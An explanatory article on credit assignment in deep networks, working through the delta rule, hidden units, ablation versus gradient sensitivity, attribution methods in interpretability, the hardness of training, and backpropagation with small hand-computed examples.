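# Credit assignment in deep networks

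## The problem: which hidden units caused the error

Credit assignment in a neural network means working out how much each part of the network contributed to the result and which way that part should change to improve the result. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) defined it as giving credit or blame to individual processing elements according to what each contributed to the final output. The problem is usually compared to working out which moves did most to win or lose a chess game. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) made that comparison, then narrowed the question for networks to which connection strengths to change, since networks learn by changing them.

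A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection's strength is a number called its weight, which learning can change. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and outputs a simple function of the sum. This output is the unit's activity. Units sit in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output layer holds the answer. Any layers in between are hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them.

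Training needs examples, each of which pairs an input with a target, the output the network should give. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the actual output is; a common choice is half the squared difference between output and target. The gradient is the list of rates, one for each weight, at which the loss changes when that weight changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples. The size of each step is proportional to the weight's rate and to a constant called the learning rate.

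So the gradient already answers the credit question, weight by weight. The trouble lies in getting hold of it for the hidden layers.

### One layer: every output has its target

Suppose a single output unit has two inputs, 2 and 1, on connections with weights 2 and −1. Its output y is the weighted sum, with no activation function: 2·2 + (−1)·1 = 3. If the target t is 1, y is too high by 2, and the loss is ½(3 − 1)² = 2.

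The loss changes with the output at the rate y − t, which here is 2. This rate is the unit's error signal, δ. The output changes with each weight at a rate equal to the input on that connection, because the weight multiplies that input. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient, which is 2·2 = 4 for the first weight and 2·1 = 2 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move from 2 to 1.6 and from −1 to −1.2. The output becomes 1.6·2 − 1.2·1 = 2, and the loss falls from 2 to ½.

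In general form, for a weight w on a connection that carries input x, with learning rate η:

change in w = −η · (y − t) · x

This is the delta rule, which goes back to Widrow and Hoff in 1960. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) showed that for units that output the weighted sum of their inputs, the rule amounts to gradient descent on the squared error. The formula uses only quantities available at the connection or at the unit it feeds. If a connection's input was zero, it did not contribute to the error and its weight does not change. Each output unit has its own target and incoming weights, so the problem splits into a separate one for each unit. The loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights with a single minimum value, which small enough steps will reach.

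### Why XOR needs a hidden unit

A rule that always finds the best weights is of little use when even those weights perform poorly. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), which has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a target of 1 when exactly one input is 1.

No single unit can compute XOR. Consider a threshold unit, which outputs 1 when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0) the sum is 0 and the target is 0, so θ must be at least 0. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) the target is 1, so each of the two weights must exceed θ. Their sum then exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit outputs 1 for (1, 1), where the target is 0. A unit that outputs the weighted sum plus an adjustable constant also fails. The delta rule brings both of its weights to zero and the constant to ½, so it outputs ½ for every input.

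Rumelhart and colleagues argued that a network without hidden units fails on XOR because it maps similar inputs to similar outputs, while XOR requires the same output for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have nothing in common. They solved this by adding one hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on. It receives both inputs with weights of +1 and has a threshold of 1.5. The output unit receives both inputs directly with weights of +1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

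| Inputs | Hidden unit's sum | Hidden activity | Output unit's sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Somebody chose that hidden unit's job by hand. The examples list only inputs and outputs, so they don't specify that a hidden unit should detect when both inputs are on. Other jobs would also work. The network still computes XOR if we lower the hidden unit's threshold to 0.5, so that it comes on when at least one input is on, give it a weight of +2 to the output unit, and change the direct weights to −1. The hidden unit is now on for the input (0, 1), where before it was off. Whether it should be on depends on the weights around it, which also have to be learned.

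Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that the desired states of hidden units "are not specified by the task". They did not count the feature detectors in perceptrons, the learning machines of the late 1950s and 1960s, as hidden units. These detectors were between input and output, but designers fixed their incoming connections by hand, so the detectors never learned.

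By 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had worked out in detail what networks without hidden units cannot do. They also pointed out that, with enough hidden units, some recoding of the inputs always supports the required mapping, but nobody had a rule guaranteed to find it. Some researchers let hidden units organise themselves without targets, so nothing ensured that the resulting features suited the task. Others assumed a plausible set of features.

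### The name, and two kinds of credit

Minsky introduced the name "credit assignment" in 1961, before the XOR debate, in the essay "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". He observed that the single result of a chess game, a win or a loss, depends on a huge number of internal decisions. If there were a million, he thought, giving each a millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were nearly independent, and machines built with such independent decisions are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

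Minsky's cautionary example was a program by R. M. Friedberg meant to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random for a very simple simulated computer, ran them on a task such as computing the AND of two bits, and after a success made each instruction more likely to be chosen again for the same position in the program. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit belongs only to working groups of instructions, because an instruction has no merit alone. The same applies to the hidden unit in the XOR network, since "on" is right with one set of surrounding weights and wrong with another.

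Sutton (1984), in *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the two sides of the problem separate names. Temporal credit assignment divides credit among events at different times, as when working out which of forty moves lost a game. Structural credit assignment divides it among the parts of the system that made a given move, which Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, described as the component structures, or internal decisions, behind an action. The temporal problem remains a central difficulty of reinforcement learning because rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it a longstanding challenge.

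A network that classifies photographs from labelled examples gets feedback on each photograph immediately, so it has no temporal credit assignment problem. It still has the structural problem of determining which hidden units caused the error.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The output unit in the delta-rule example had inputs of 2 and 1. Here, two layers of hidden units produce those inputs from a single input of 1. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The output unit still outputs its weighted sum, even when it is negative.

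| Unit | Layer | Incoming weights | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | first hidden | 1 from the input | 1·1 = 1 |
| a2 | first hidden | 2 from the input | 2·1 = 2 |
| b1 | second hidden | 1 from a1, 0.5 from a2 | 1·1 + 0.5·2 = 2 |
| b2 | second hidden | −1 from a1, 1 from a2 | −1·1 + 1·2 = 1 |
| y | output | 2 from b1, −1 from b2 | 2·2 − 1·1 = 3 |

The target is 1 and the loss is again ½(3 − 1)² = 2. The delta rule gives the updates for the two weights into y as before. The other six weights feed four hidden units, and the example has no target for any of these units.

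The most active unit in the first hidden layer, a2, affects the output by two routes. Through b1, where the weights are 0.5 and then 2, more activity in a2 pushes the output up. Through b2, where the weights are 1 and then −1, it pushes the output down. So we can't tell from the size of a2's activity, or from any single connection leaving it, whether a2 should have been larger or smaller. More generally, Ororbia pointed out that the effect of an early unit depends on all the connections and activity that come after it, and that credit assignment gets harder as that chain gets longer.

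The example also doesn't show which weight is to blame. Reducing the weight from b1 to the output from 2 to 1 gives the correct output, 2 − 1 = 1. Reducing the weight from the input to a1 from 1 to ⅓ instead makes b1 4/3 and b2 5/3, so the output is 8/3 − 5/3 = 1, which is also correct. The choice hardly matters with one example, but it matters a great deal with a million, because each correction changes the outputs for all the other examples.

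### Why the early layers cannot be ignored

This problem matters because hidden layers need to learn and networks need several of them. The argument has three steps.

The first is that a deep network can compute some functions with far fewer units than a shallow one. For example, two ReLU units can compute a function of one number x that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. The formula is 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), where the ½ comes from an adjustable constant in the second unit. Feeding the result into a second pair with the same weights gives a curve with two peaks, and a third pair gives four. After ten such layers, with twenty hidden units in all, the curve has 512 peaks made of 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit can add only one bend to the curve, so the same shape needs at least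 1,023 units. This example was constructed to favour depth. It proves that such functions exist, but does not show whether recognising a dog is one of them.

The features in early layers also have to suit the layers above. In the ten-layer construction, suppose the first pair produced a peak of height 0.4 instead of 1. The second pair folds the curve only where its input exceeds ½, so it would just double the height, and one fold would be lost. This would happen even though the second pair's weights are correct for a peak of height 1.

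Something similar happens in networks that learned from data. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) trained an eight-layer convolutional network (one whose units each respond to a small patch of the image) on half of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It classified 62.5% of new images correctly. They then froze the first few trained layers, reset all the layers above to random values and retrained those upper layers on the same task. With one or two layers frozen, the network regained its original accuracy. When the frozen layers ended near the middle of the network, particularly at layer 4 or 5, it did not, even though the values erased from the upper layers had been a good solution. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways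 that the upper layers could not relearn alone. When they let the frozen layers learn as well, the loss in accuracy disappeared.

If the value of an early feature depends on what later layers do with it, a learning rule needs information about those later effects to improve the feature. Backpropagation supplies this information by carrying the error backward through the layers.

The problem might be avoidable if early features don't have to be good. A large enough set of random features might contain whatever the top layer needs, and the delta rule would then be the only learning rule the network required.

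### Freezing the hidden layers at random

Researchers can test this directly by giving the hidden layers random weights, keeping those weights fixed, and training only what is above them. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) includes this control for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) includes it for AlexNet, an older and shallower one. In both, a single trained layer predicts the ImageNet class from the activity at one of five depths. The figures are the percentages of images classified correctly, and random guessing would score 0.1.

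| Depth | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, trained | AlexNet, random | AlexNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 33.3 | 17.1 | 36.3 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 48.7 | 16.9 | 44.2 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 67.9 | 16.3 | 48.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 75.5 | 14.1 | 50.5 |

Random layers produce somewhat useful features, but their accuracy peaks at the second depth and then declines, while in the trained networks accuracy rises with each additional stage. Further depth therefore helps only if the layers learn. In the first row, training ResNet-50 raises the accuracy of a classifier applied directly to the earliest stage by only two points. Most of the benefit of good early features comes from what later layers compute from them.

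In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) tested how much random networks could do. They took one output from each of thousands of separately randomised networks and trained a single layer on those outputs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images in ten and a hundred classes, this classifier was more accurate than the same classifier trained on raw pixels, for every network design they tried. Training the networks improved the results further. On CIFAR-10, making a plain fully connected network deeper did not improve its random features, but it also made the network harder to train, so this experiment is weaker evidence about depth than the ImageNet figures in the table.

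The fault might lie in giving a single layer too much to do. Yosinski and colleagues froze only the first few layers at random weights and trained everything above them. Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was near chance from three onward. However, the run with three random layers never converged, and they thought other settings might do much better. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues had found random filters almost as good as learned ones, in networks of two or three layers on a much smaller set of images.

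*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) tests this with a control in small models that have to represent more features than they have dimensions. At a width of 100, an untrained model scored 4.373 on the main performance measure. Training only the readout, the final layer, on top of a frozen random code gave 4.122, no better than no training. Training both the code and the readout gave 6.014. The pattern was the same at a width of 200, where the corresponding scores were 6.272, 5.874 and 8.060.

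*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) reports the most awkward result for the argument. It froze the spatial filters of convolutional networks, the weights that compare neighbouring pixels, at random values and trained the rest of each network as usual. ResNet-50 and three other designs lost only 1.6 to 1.9 points of accuracy, while others lost at least 16. The designs that lost little all had an extra set of weights after each spatial filter, which mixes the outputs of many filters at the same position. By learning the mixture, a network can assemble useful filters out of random ones, so a good share of its weights can stay random with little loss of accuracy. This reduces the number of weights that need credit, but credit must still reach the layers near the input, because they also contain mixing weights, and training those requires information about their effects later in the network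 just as training the filters would have.

The frozen-layer controls are limited in what they can prove. A random frozen layer gets no information, so its failure does not show how exact the information has to be, or even whether it must concern the task at hand. The 2019 benchmark also includes a ResNet-50 whose hidden layers learned without class labels. It was trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the photographs, with the puzzle error passing back through all its layers. A classifier trained on its fourth stage then named 45.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 8.0% for random weights and 67.9% for training on the labels themselves. Yosinski and colleagues trained a network on one random half of the ImageNet classes and moved its first two layers into a network for the other half. The transferred layers worked almost as well as layers trained for the new classes from the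 start.

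## What it means for a unit to be responsible

A hidden unit can be responsible for an error in three senses, and each gives a different number. Sensitivity is the error signal δ, the rate at which the loss changes when the unit's activity changes slightly. Contribution is the change in the loss when we remove the unit, usually by setting its activity to zero and recomputing every later layer. Correction is the change in the unit's activity that would have made the output right, or as nearly right as possible.

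Let a be the unit's activity and L(a) the loss as a function of it, with the other units in the same layer held fixed. Then:

- sensitivity = the slope of L at the actual activity
- contribution = L(0) − L(a), which is negative if removing the unit lowers the loss
- correction = a* − a, where a* is the activity that makes L smallest

If L were linear in a, the contribution would be −a times the sensitivity. A network's loss is rarely linear, so the contribution can differ greatly from this product.

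### The three measures in the small network

In the small network from the previous section, the hidden activities are 1, 2, 2 and 1, the output is 3, the target is 1 and the loss is 2. The table gives all three measures for each hidden unit.

| Unit | Activity | Sensitivity | Change in loss on removal, estimated from sensitivity | Actual change in loss on removal | Activity that makes the output 1 |
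|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 6 | −6 | −1.5 | ⅓ |
| a2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | none; 0 comes closest |
| b1 | 2 | 4 | −8 | 0 | 1 |
| b2 | 1 | −2 | +2 | +2.5 | 3 |

Multiplying the rates along each route from a unit to the loss and adding the products gives the unit's sensitivity. Backpropagation does this for all units in one backward sweep. The output's error signal is 2. It reaches b1 through a weight of 2, giving 4, and b2 through a weight of −1, giving −2. For a2, the route through b1 gives 0.5·4 = 2 and the route through b2 gives 1·(−2) = −2, so its sensitivity is zero.

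Removing a2 nevertheless changes the loss. It lowers b1 from 2 to 1, which reduces the output by 2. It also lowers b2's weighted sum from 1 to −1, so b2 switches off, which adds 1 back. The output falls from 3 to 2 and the loss from 2 to 0.5. The two routes cancel only while b2 is on, so the output is 3 for any a2 above 1 and 2 + a2 below that. The gradient at a2 = 2 is zero because the output is flat there, and it doesn't reflect the slope below a2 = 1.

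The unit b1 has the opposite pattern. Its sensitivity is 4, but removing it leaves the loss at 2, because the output moves from 2 above the target to 2 below it. A zero contribution doesn't mean that b1 was right, since halving its activity would have fixed the output. Corrections have problems too. Setting either b1 to 1 or b2 to 3 fixes the output, but doing both gives an output of −1. Changing a2 alone cannot fix the output, because a ReLU's activity cannot go below zero.

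Because a2's sensitivity is zero, a gradient step doesn't change the weight from the input to a2. It does change the weights leaving a2, because b1 and b2 have nonzero error signals, and those changes upset the cancellation. After one step on all eight weights with a learning rate of 0.01, the output is about 2.23, the loss is 0.76 and a2's sensitivity is about −0.29. The next step will therefore increase a2, although removing it would still lower the loss, to 0.30. This is possible because the sensitivity describes the effect of a small change in a2, while removing a2 is a large change.

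### How well the gradient estimates a removal

In research on how language models work, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the size of the change in the model's behaviour when the component's activity on one prompt is replaced with its activity on another. Measuring this takes a separate run of the model for every component, and Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activities on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The contributions can instead be estimated from gradients, by multiplying each change in activity by the sensitivity of the model's behaviour to that activity. This needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the neurons.

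Kramár and colleagues found two common ways for this estimate to miss important components. In the first, the component feeds a function that is flat at the current activity but not at the replacement. In the second, which explains a2's estimate of zero, effects along different paths nearly cancel. To address cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Similarly, blocking the gradient through b1 here gives a2 a sensitivity of −2 and blocking it through b2 gives 2, so the average absolute value is 2 instead of 0.

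Gradient estimates can agree poorly with the measured effects of replacing activities. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), they explained only about 27% of the variation in those effects and were about twice as large on average. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the change. The curvature of the component's own activation function predicted the error poorly, and using it as a correction was worse than making none. They instead added a second-order term that measures how the gradient changes through the whole network, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, applying the correction in five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82%.

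Such a correction would not help with a2, because the loss is flat around a2 = 2, so its gradient and curvature are both zero there. Removing a2 in two steps does work. The step from 2 to 1 contributes nothing, and the step from 1 to 0 gives exactly −1.5 if b2 is counted as off at its threshold. This works because the second step uses the gradient at a2 = 1, while a single gradient at a2 = 2 reflects only the loss near that point.

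A unit's contribution, however, depends on what replaces its removed activity, so the gradient has no single fixed quantity to estimate. Replacing a2's activity of 2 with 1 has no effect, replacing it with 0.5 lowers the loss to 1.125, and replacing it with 0 lowers the loss to 0.5. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) made this point about language models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that setting a component to zero, to its average and to its value on another prompt are different doses of one intervention, and that the data determine the size of each dose.

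### Changing several weights at once

A learning rule changes all the weights together, but each entry in the gradient is computed with the other weights held fixed. In a chain of three weights, each 1, with no activation functions, the output is the input times the product of the weights. With an input of 1 and a target of 2, the output is 1, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.5, and the gradient for each weight is −1.

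Raising one weight to 1.5 makes the output 1.5 and cuts the loss to 0.125. The gradient gives the same advice for all three weights, so a learning rate of 0.5 raises each of them to 1.5. The output is then 1.5³ = 3.375, well past the target, and the loss rises to about 0.95. If each weight rises by r, the output is

(1 + r)³ = 1 + 3r + 3r² + r³

The gradient accounts only for the term 3r, which is 1.5 here. The other two terms add 0.875. One comes from pairs of weights and the other from all three together, so no weight's individual credit includes them.

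Smaller steps shrink these terms faster than they shrink 3r. In this chain, the loss ends lower than it started as long as each weight rises by less than 44%. With fifty weights of 1, the limit is 2.2%. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) derived a similar limit for general networks of L layers in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, assuming that the gradient changes by the same kind of product. If the update follows the gradient exactly, the loss falls as long as every layer's weights change by a fraction smaller than 2^(1/L) − 1, which is 26% for three layers and 1.4% for fifty. They also perturbed networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The loss and the gradient changed almost exponentially with the size of the perturbation in a 16-layer network, and much more mildly in a 2-layer network.

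### Units that back each other up

Interactions also hide credit when two units are redundant. Suppose units u and v both output 1 and feed two ReLU units. One outputs u + v = 2, the other outputs u + v − 1 = 1, and the network's output is the first minus the second, 1. If the target is 0, the loss is 0.5. Removing either u or v leaves the output at 1, but removing both brings it to the target. The sensitivities of u and v are also zero because the two paths to the output cancel, and no change to either unit alone would lower the loss, so all of the credit belongs to the pair.

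One way to divide the credit is to average each unit's effect over every order of removal, which gives u and v half each. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Computing it exactly requires the loss for every subset of units, and twenty units have more than a million subsets.

Trained networks contain backups, components that compensate when others are disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. Each attention layer has parallel parts called heads. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, three heads help complete a sentence with the right one of two names. *Conditional Co-Ablation*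 (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling all three reduced the model's margin in favour of the right name from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads made up for them. Disabling all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of disabling each one alone.

Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activity, sensitivity and removal effect as a unit that does nothing, so any score computed from only those three numbers will be the same for both. Their method measures each head's removal effect once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect increases. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

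Ahmad and colleagues disputed the idea that backups switch on. They argued that the compensating parts already oppose the main component in the intact model, and that removing it just ends their opposition. In the small network, for example, b2 subtracts 1 from the output before a2 is removed and nothing afterwards, so the output falls by 1 instead of the 2 that b1's change alone would cause. In four language models judging whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 later directions (single neurons or fixed patterns of activity) responded to the main neurons in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those opposed them. They had selected directions linked to words for true and false, so those proportions may not hold for whole models. On either account, the effect of a single removal understates what the removed part was doing.

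A redundant part can also be enough to change a decision without being needed to produce it, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves in a simplified model. For example, suppose a decision depends on the sign of a sum to which two parts contribute −½ each. Setting either part to zero leaves the sum at −½, so the decision stays the same. Changing either part to +1 makes the sum +½ and reverses the decision.

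### Identical units

When two units in a layer start with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, they compute the same activity and receive the same error signal. Gradient descent changes them in the same way, so they stay identical after every step. The University of Edinburgh's *Fitting and initializing neural networks* warns against starting with all weights at zero for this reason.

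Two units that start identical can never learn the peak function from the previous section, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), however long training lasts. The peak needs two units that bend the curve at different places, and these units always bend it at the same place. The gradient is accurate here, since a small change to either unit has the same effect on the loss. But by symmetry the loss has zero slope in any direction that moves the two units apart by equal and opposite amounts, even if separating them would eventually reduce the loss a great deal.

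The usual solution is to start with random weights. Which unit ends up with which role then depends partly on chance, and this choice has no basis in the examples.

### Why finding the best weights is hard

Choosing roles for hidden units is also what makes training hard. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest considered a network with n inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit. They proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds make this network classify every training example correctly is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm always finds one in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Such an algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them.

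The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into training examples. The problem is to divide items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely into one group. For three items and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the network must reject 100, 010 and 001, which stand for the items, and accept 000 as well as 110 and 011, which stand for the subsets. Six further examples, using three extra input units, ensure that the output unit accepts an example only when both hidden units are on.

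Because both hidden units must be on for 000, each has a threshold θ below zero. If a hidden unit rejects both 100 and 010, the two corresponding weights are each at most θ. Their sum is at most 2θ, which is below θ, so the unit also rejects 110, which the network must accept. The two hidden units must therefore divide the items between them so that neither unit rejects every item in a listed subset. Here one unit can reject 010 and the other 100 and 001. The labels specify which examples the network must reject but not which hidden unit should reject each one, and finding a consistent division is the hard part.

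This result means that no method, including gradient descent, can always find perfect weights efficiently unless every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution. It concerns the worst case, though, and Blum and Rivest noted that a different network or input encoding might make the same examples easy. They gave the example of a network whose output unit computes XOR. Training it is still NP-complete, but a single unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can learn, in polynomial time, any examples that the network could classify.

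Their proof also covers only threshold units, which ordinary gradient descent cannot train because their sensitivity is zero wherever it is defined. Later work extended the hardness result to the units that networks now use. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that minimising the error of a network of just two ReLUs is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even when a perfect fit exists. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved the same for networks with only two inputs and one hidden layer of any size. Their result assumes fewer hidden units than examples. With at least as many units as examples, such a network can fit any consistent set of examples exactly, so these worst cases disappear.

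Computing a gradient can be easy even when finding good weights is hard. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, studied deep networks whose weights have a limited number of digits. With ReLU units, deciding whether any weights achieve a low enough loss is NP-complete, while computing the exact gradient takes polynomial time. If units instead compute a polynomial, such as the square of their input, even finding the sign of one gradient entry is probably intractable in the worst case.

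### Why learning rules use sensitivity

Sensitivity takes less computation than contribution, since one backward pass gives it for every unit, while contribution takes a run for each unit and far more for groups. Contribution would also be the wrong quantity for most updates, because a learning rule needs a direction for each weight, which sensitivity provides. For example, removing b1 has no effect on the loss, even though b1's activity should fall by half.

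Sensitivities can also be added together for small steps: the total change in the loss is approximately the sum of each weight's change times its sensitivity. A small enough step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss whenever the gradient isn't zero. Corrections to separate units aren't guaranteed to lower the loss when combined, as b1 and b2 showed, and a correction that suits one example may spoil the output for others. Rules that give each layer a target state have to deal with both problems.

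Errors in sensitivity matter less in training than in explaining a finished network. An explanation often rests on one large intervention, whose effect the gradient may estimate badly. Training takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so a2's zero credit lasted for only one step. In the chain of three weights, a learning rate of 0.1 raises each weight to 1.1 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.22, and the next gradient is computed at the new weights. But recomputing the gradient cannot separate identical units. It also cannot revive a ReLU that is off for every example, because the loss's sensitivity to that unit's incoming weights stays at zero unless changes in earlier layers switch the unit back on.

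## Backpropagation: passing the error back layer by layer

Backpropagation computes the error signal of every unit in a network, working back from the output one layer at a time, and uses these signals to calculate the gradient for every weight. Strictly, the name refers only to this computation. Gradient descent then uses the gradients to change the weights.

The previous section found error signals by adding up products of rates, one for each route from a unit to the loss. In the small network, a1 has only two routes. In a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 100 units and one output, a unit in the first hidden layer has 100⁹ routes, or a billion billion. At a billion routes per second, working through them one by one would take about 32 years. But the routes share most of their steps, and backpropagation computes each shared part only once.

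### The backward rule

Suppose the activity of a hidden unit j rises by a tiny amount ε. The loss changes only because the units that j feeds change. One of these is k, on a connection with weight w. Its weighted sum rises by w·ε. Its activity rises by that amount times k's slope, s, which is the rate at which a unit's activity changes with its weighted sum. The loss then changes by k's error signal times the rise in k's activity. Adding up these effects over every unit that j feeds, and dividing by ε, gives the backward rule:

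δ of j = sum over all k of (δ of k) · (s of k) · (weight from j to k)

This is the chain rule of calculus. The rule can stop at k because k's error signal already covers everything after k.

The gradient for a weight takes one more step. Raising the weight from unit i to unit j by ε raises j's weighted sum by i's activity times ε, so:

gradient = (δ of j) · (s of j) · (activity of i)

For an output unit that outputs its weighted sum, the slope is 1 and δ is y − t, so this formula is the delta rule. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore called the whole procedure the generalized delta rule. Their δ has the opposite sign and is measured at the weighted sum instead of the activity, which puts the slope in a different place in their formulas.

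### The sweep through the small network

In the small network, the input is 1, the hidden activities are 1, 2, 2 and 1, the output is 3 and the target is 1. All four ReLUs are on, so every slope is 1. The backward sweep has three steps:

- The output's error signal is 3 − 1 = 2.
- For b1 it is 2·2 = 4, and for b2 it is 2·(−1) = −2.
- For a1 it is 4·1 + (−2)·(−1) = 6, and for a2 it is 4·0.5 + (−2)·1 = 0.

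The last step uses only the error signals of b1 and b2 and the four weights between the two hidden layers, so it doesn't need to return to the output. Once the error signals are known, one multiplication gives the gradient for each weight.

| Weight | Receiving unit's error signal | Sending unit's activity | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 to y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| b2 to y | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a1 to b1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
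| a2 to b1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| a1 to b2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| a2 to b2 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| input to a1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| input to a2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can check any entry by changing its weight a little and running the network again. Raising the a2-to-b1 weight from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the output to 3.004 and the loss from 2 to 2.008008. That is an increase of 8.008 per unit of weight, close to the 8 in the table. This weight has the largest gradient of the eight, although its sending unit, a2, has an error signal of zero.

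When a unit switches off, its slope is zero and no error passes back through it. If the weight from a2 to b2 were 0.4 instead of 1, b2's weighted sum would be −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 and b2 would output zero. The output would be 4 and its error signal 3, which would give b1 an error signal of 6 and b2 one of −3. Because b2's slope would be zero, both weights into b2 would have a gradient of zero. The error signals of a1 and a2 would come only from b1, giving 6·1 = 6 for a1 and 6·0.5 = 3 for a2.

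### Why one sweep is enough

The forward pass through the small network takes eight multiplications, one for each weight. The backward sweep takes 14 more, six to pass the error signals back and eight to turn them into gradients. In a larger network of the same kind, the backward sweep needs at most two multiplications per weight, whatever the depth.

An alternative to backpropagation is to change the weights slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network after each change, as in the check above. With n weights, this takes n + 1 forward passes and gives only an approximate gradient. For a language model with eight billion weights, at one second per pass, computing a single gradient would take about 250 years.

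Forward-mode differentiation gives exact derivatives but still needs a separate sweep through the network for each weight. Alongside each activity, the sweep computes the rate at which that activity changes with the chosen weight. For the weight from the input to a1, this rate is 1 for a1, 1 for b1, −1 for b2 and 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3 for the output, so the loss changes at a rate of 2·3 = 6, as in the table. The sweeps for the two weights into b1 both end by multiplying by 2 for the weight from b1 to the output and by 2 for the output's error signal. Backpropagation does these two multiplications once and stores the result, 4, as b1's error signal.

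Mathematicians call backpropagation's approach reverse mode. For a function with n inputs and one output, computing the gradient takes one reverse pass or n forward passes, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). A forward pass can also follow a change in all the weights at once, and *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) uses this to train networks without a backward pass. But each such pass gives only one number, the rate at which the loss changes in that direction, so a random direction yields a noisy estimate of the gradient.

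Reverse mode is efficient for any calculation, not just for neural networks. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) sets out the proof. It treats the calculation as a graph of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, with a line from each number to every operation that uses it. The reverse sweep crosses each line once, and each crossing takes one multiplication, one addition and one simple derivative. Each operation has only a few inputs, so the number of lines grows in proportion to the number of operations. Computing the gradient therefore takes at most a constant times as much compute as the original calculation, and the constant does not depend on the number of weights.

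Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that computing a function built from the four arithmetic operations, together with all its partial derivatives, takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the function alone, not counting those by fixed constants. If every operation counts, the limit is four times. For example, a multiplication u·v adds two multiplications to the reverse sweep, δ·v and δ·u, for a total of three, and at most one addition, for a total of four operations.

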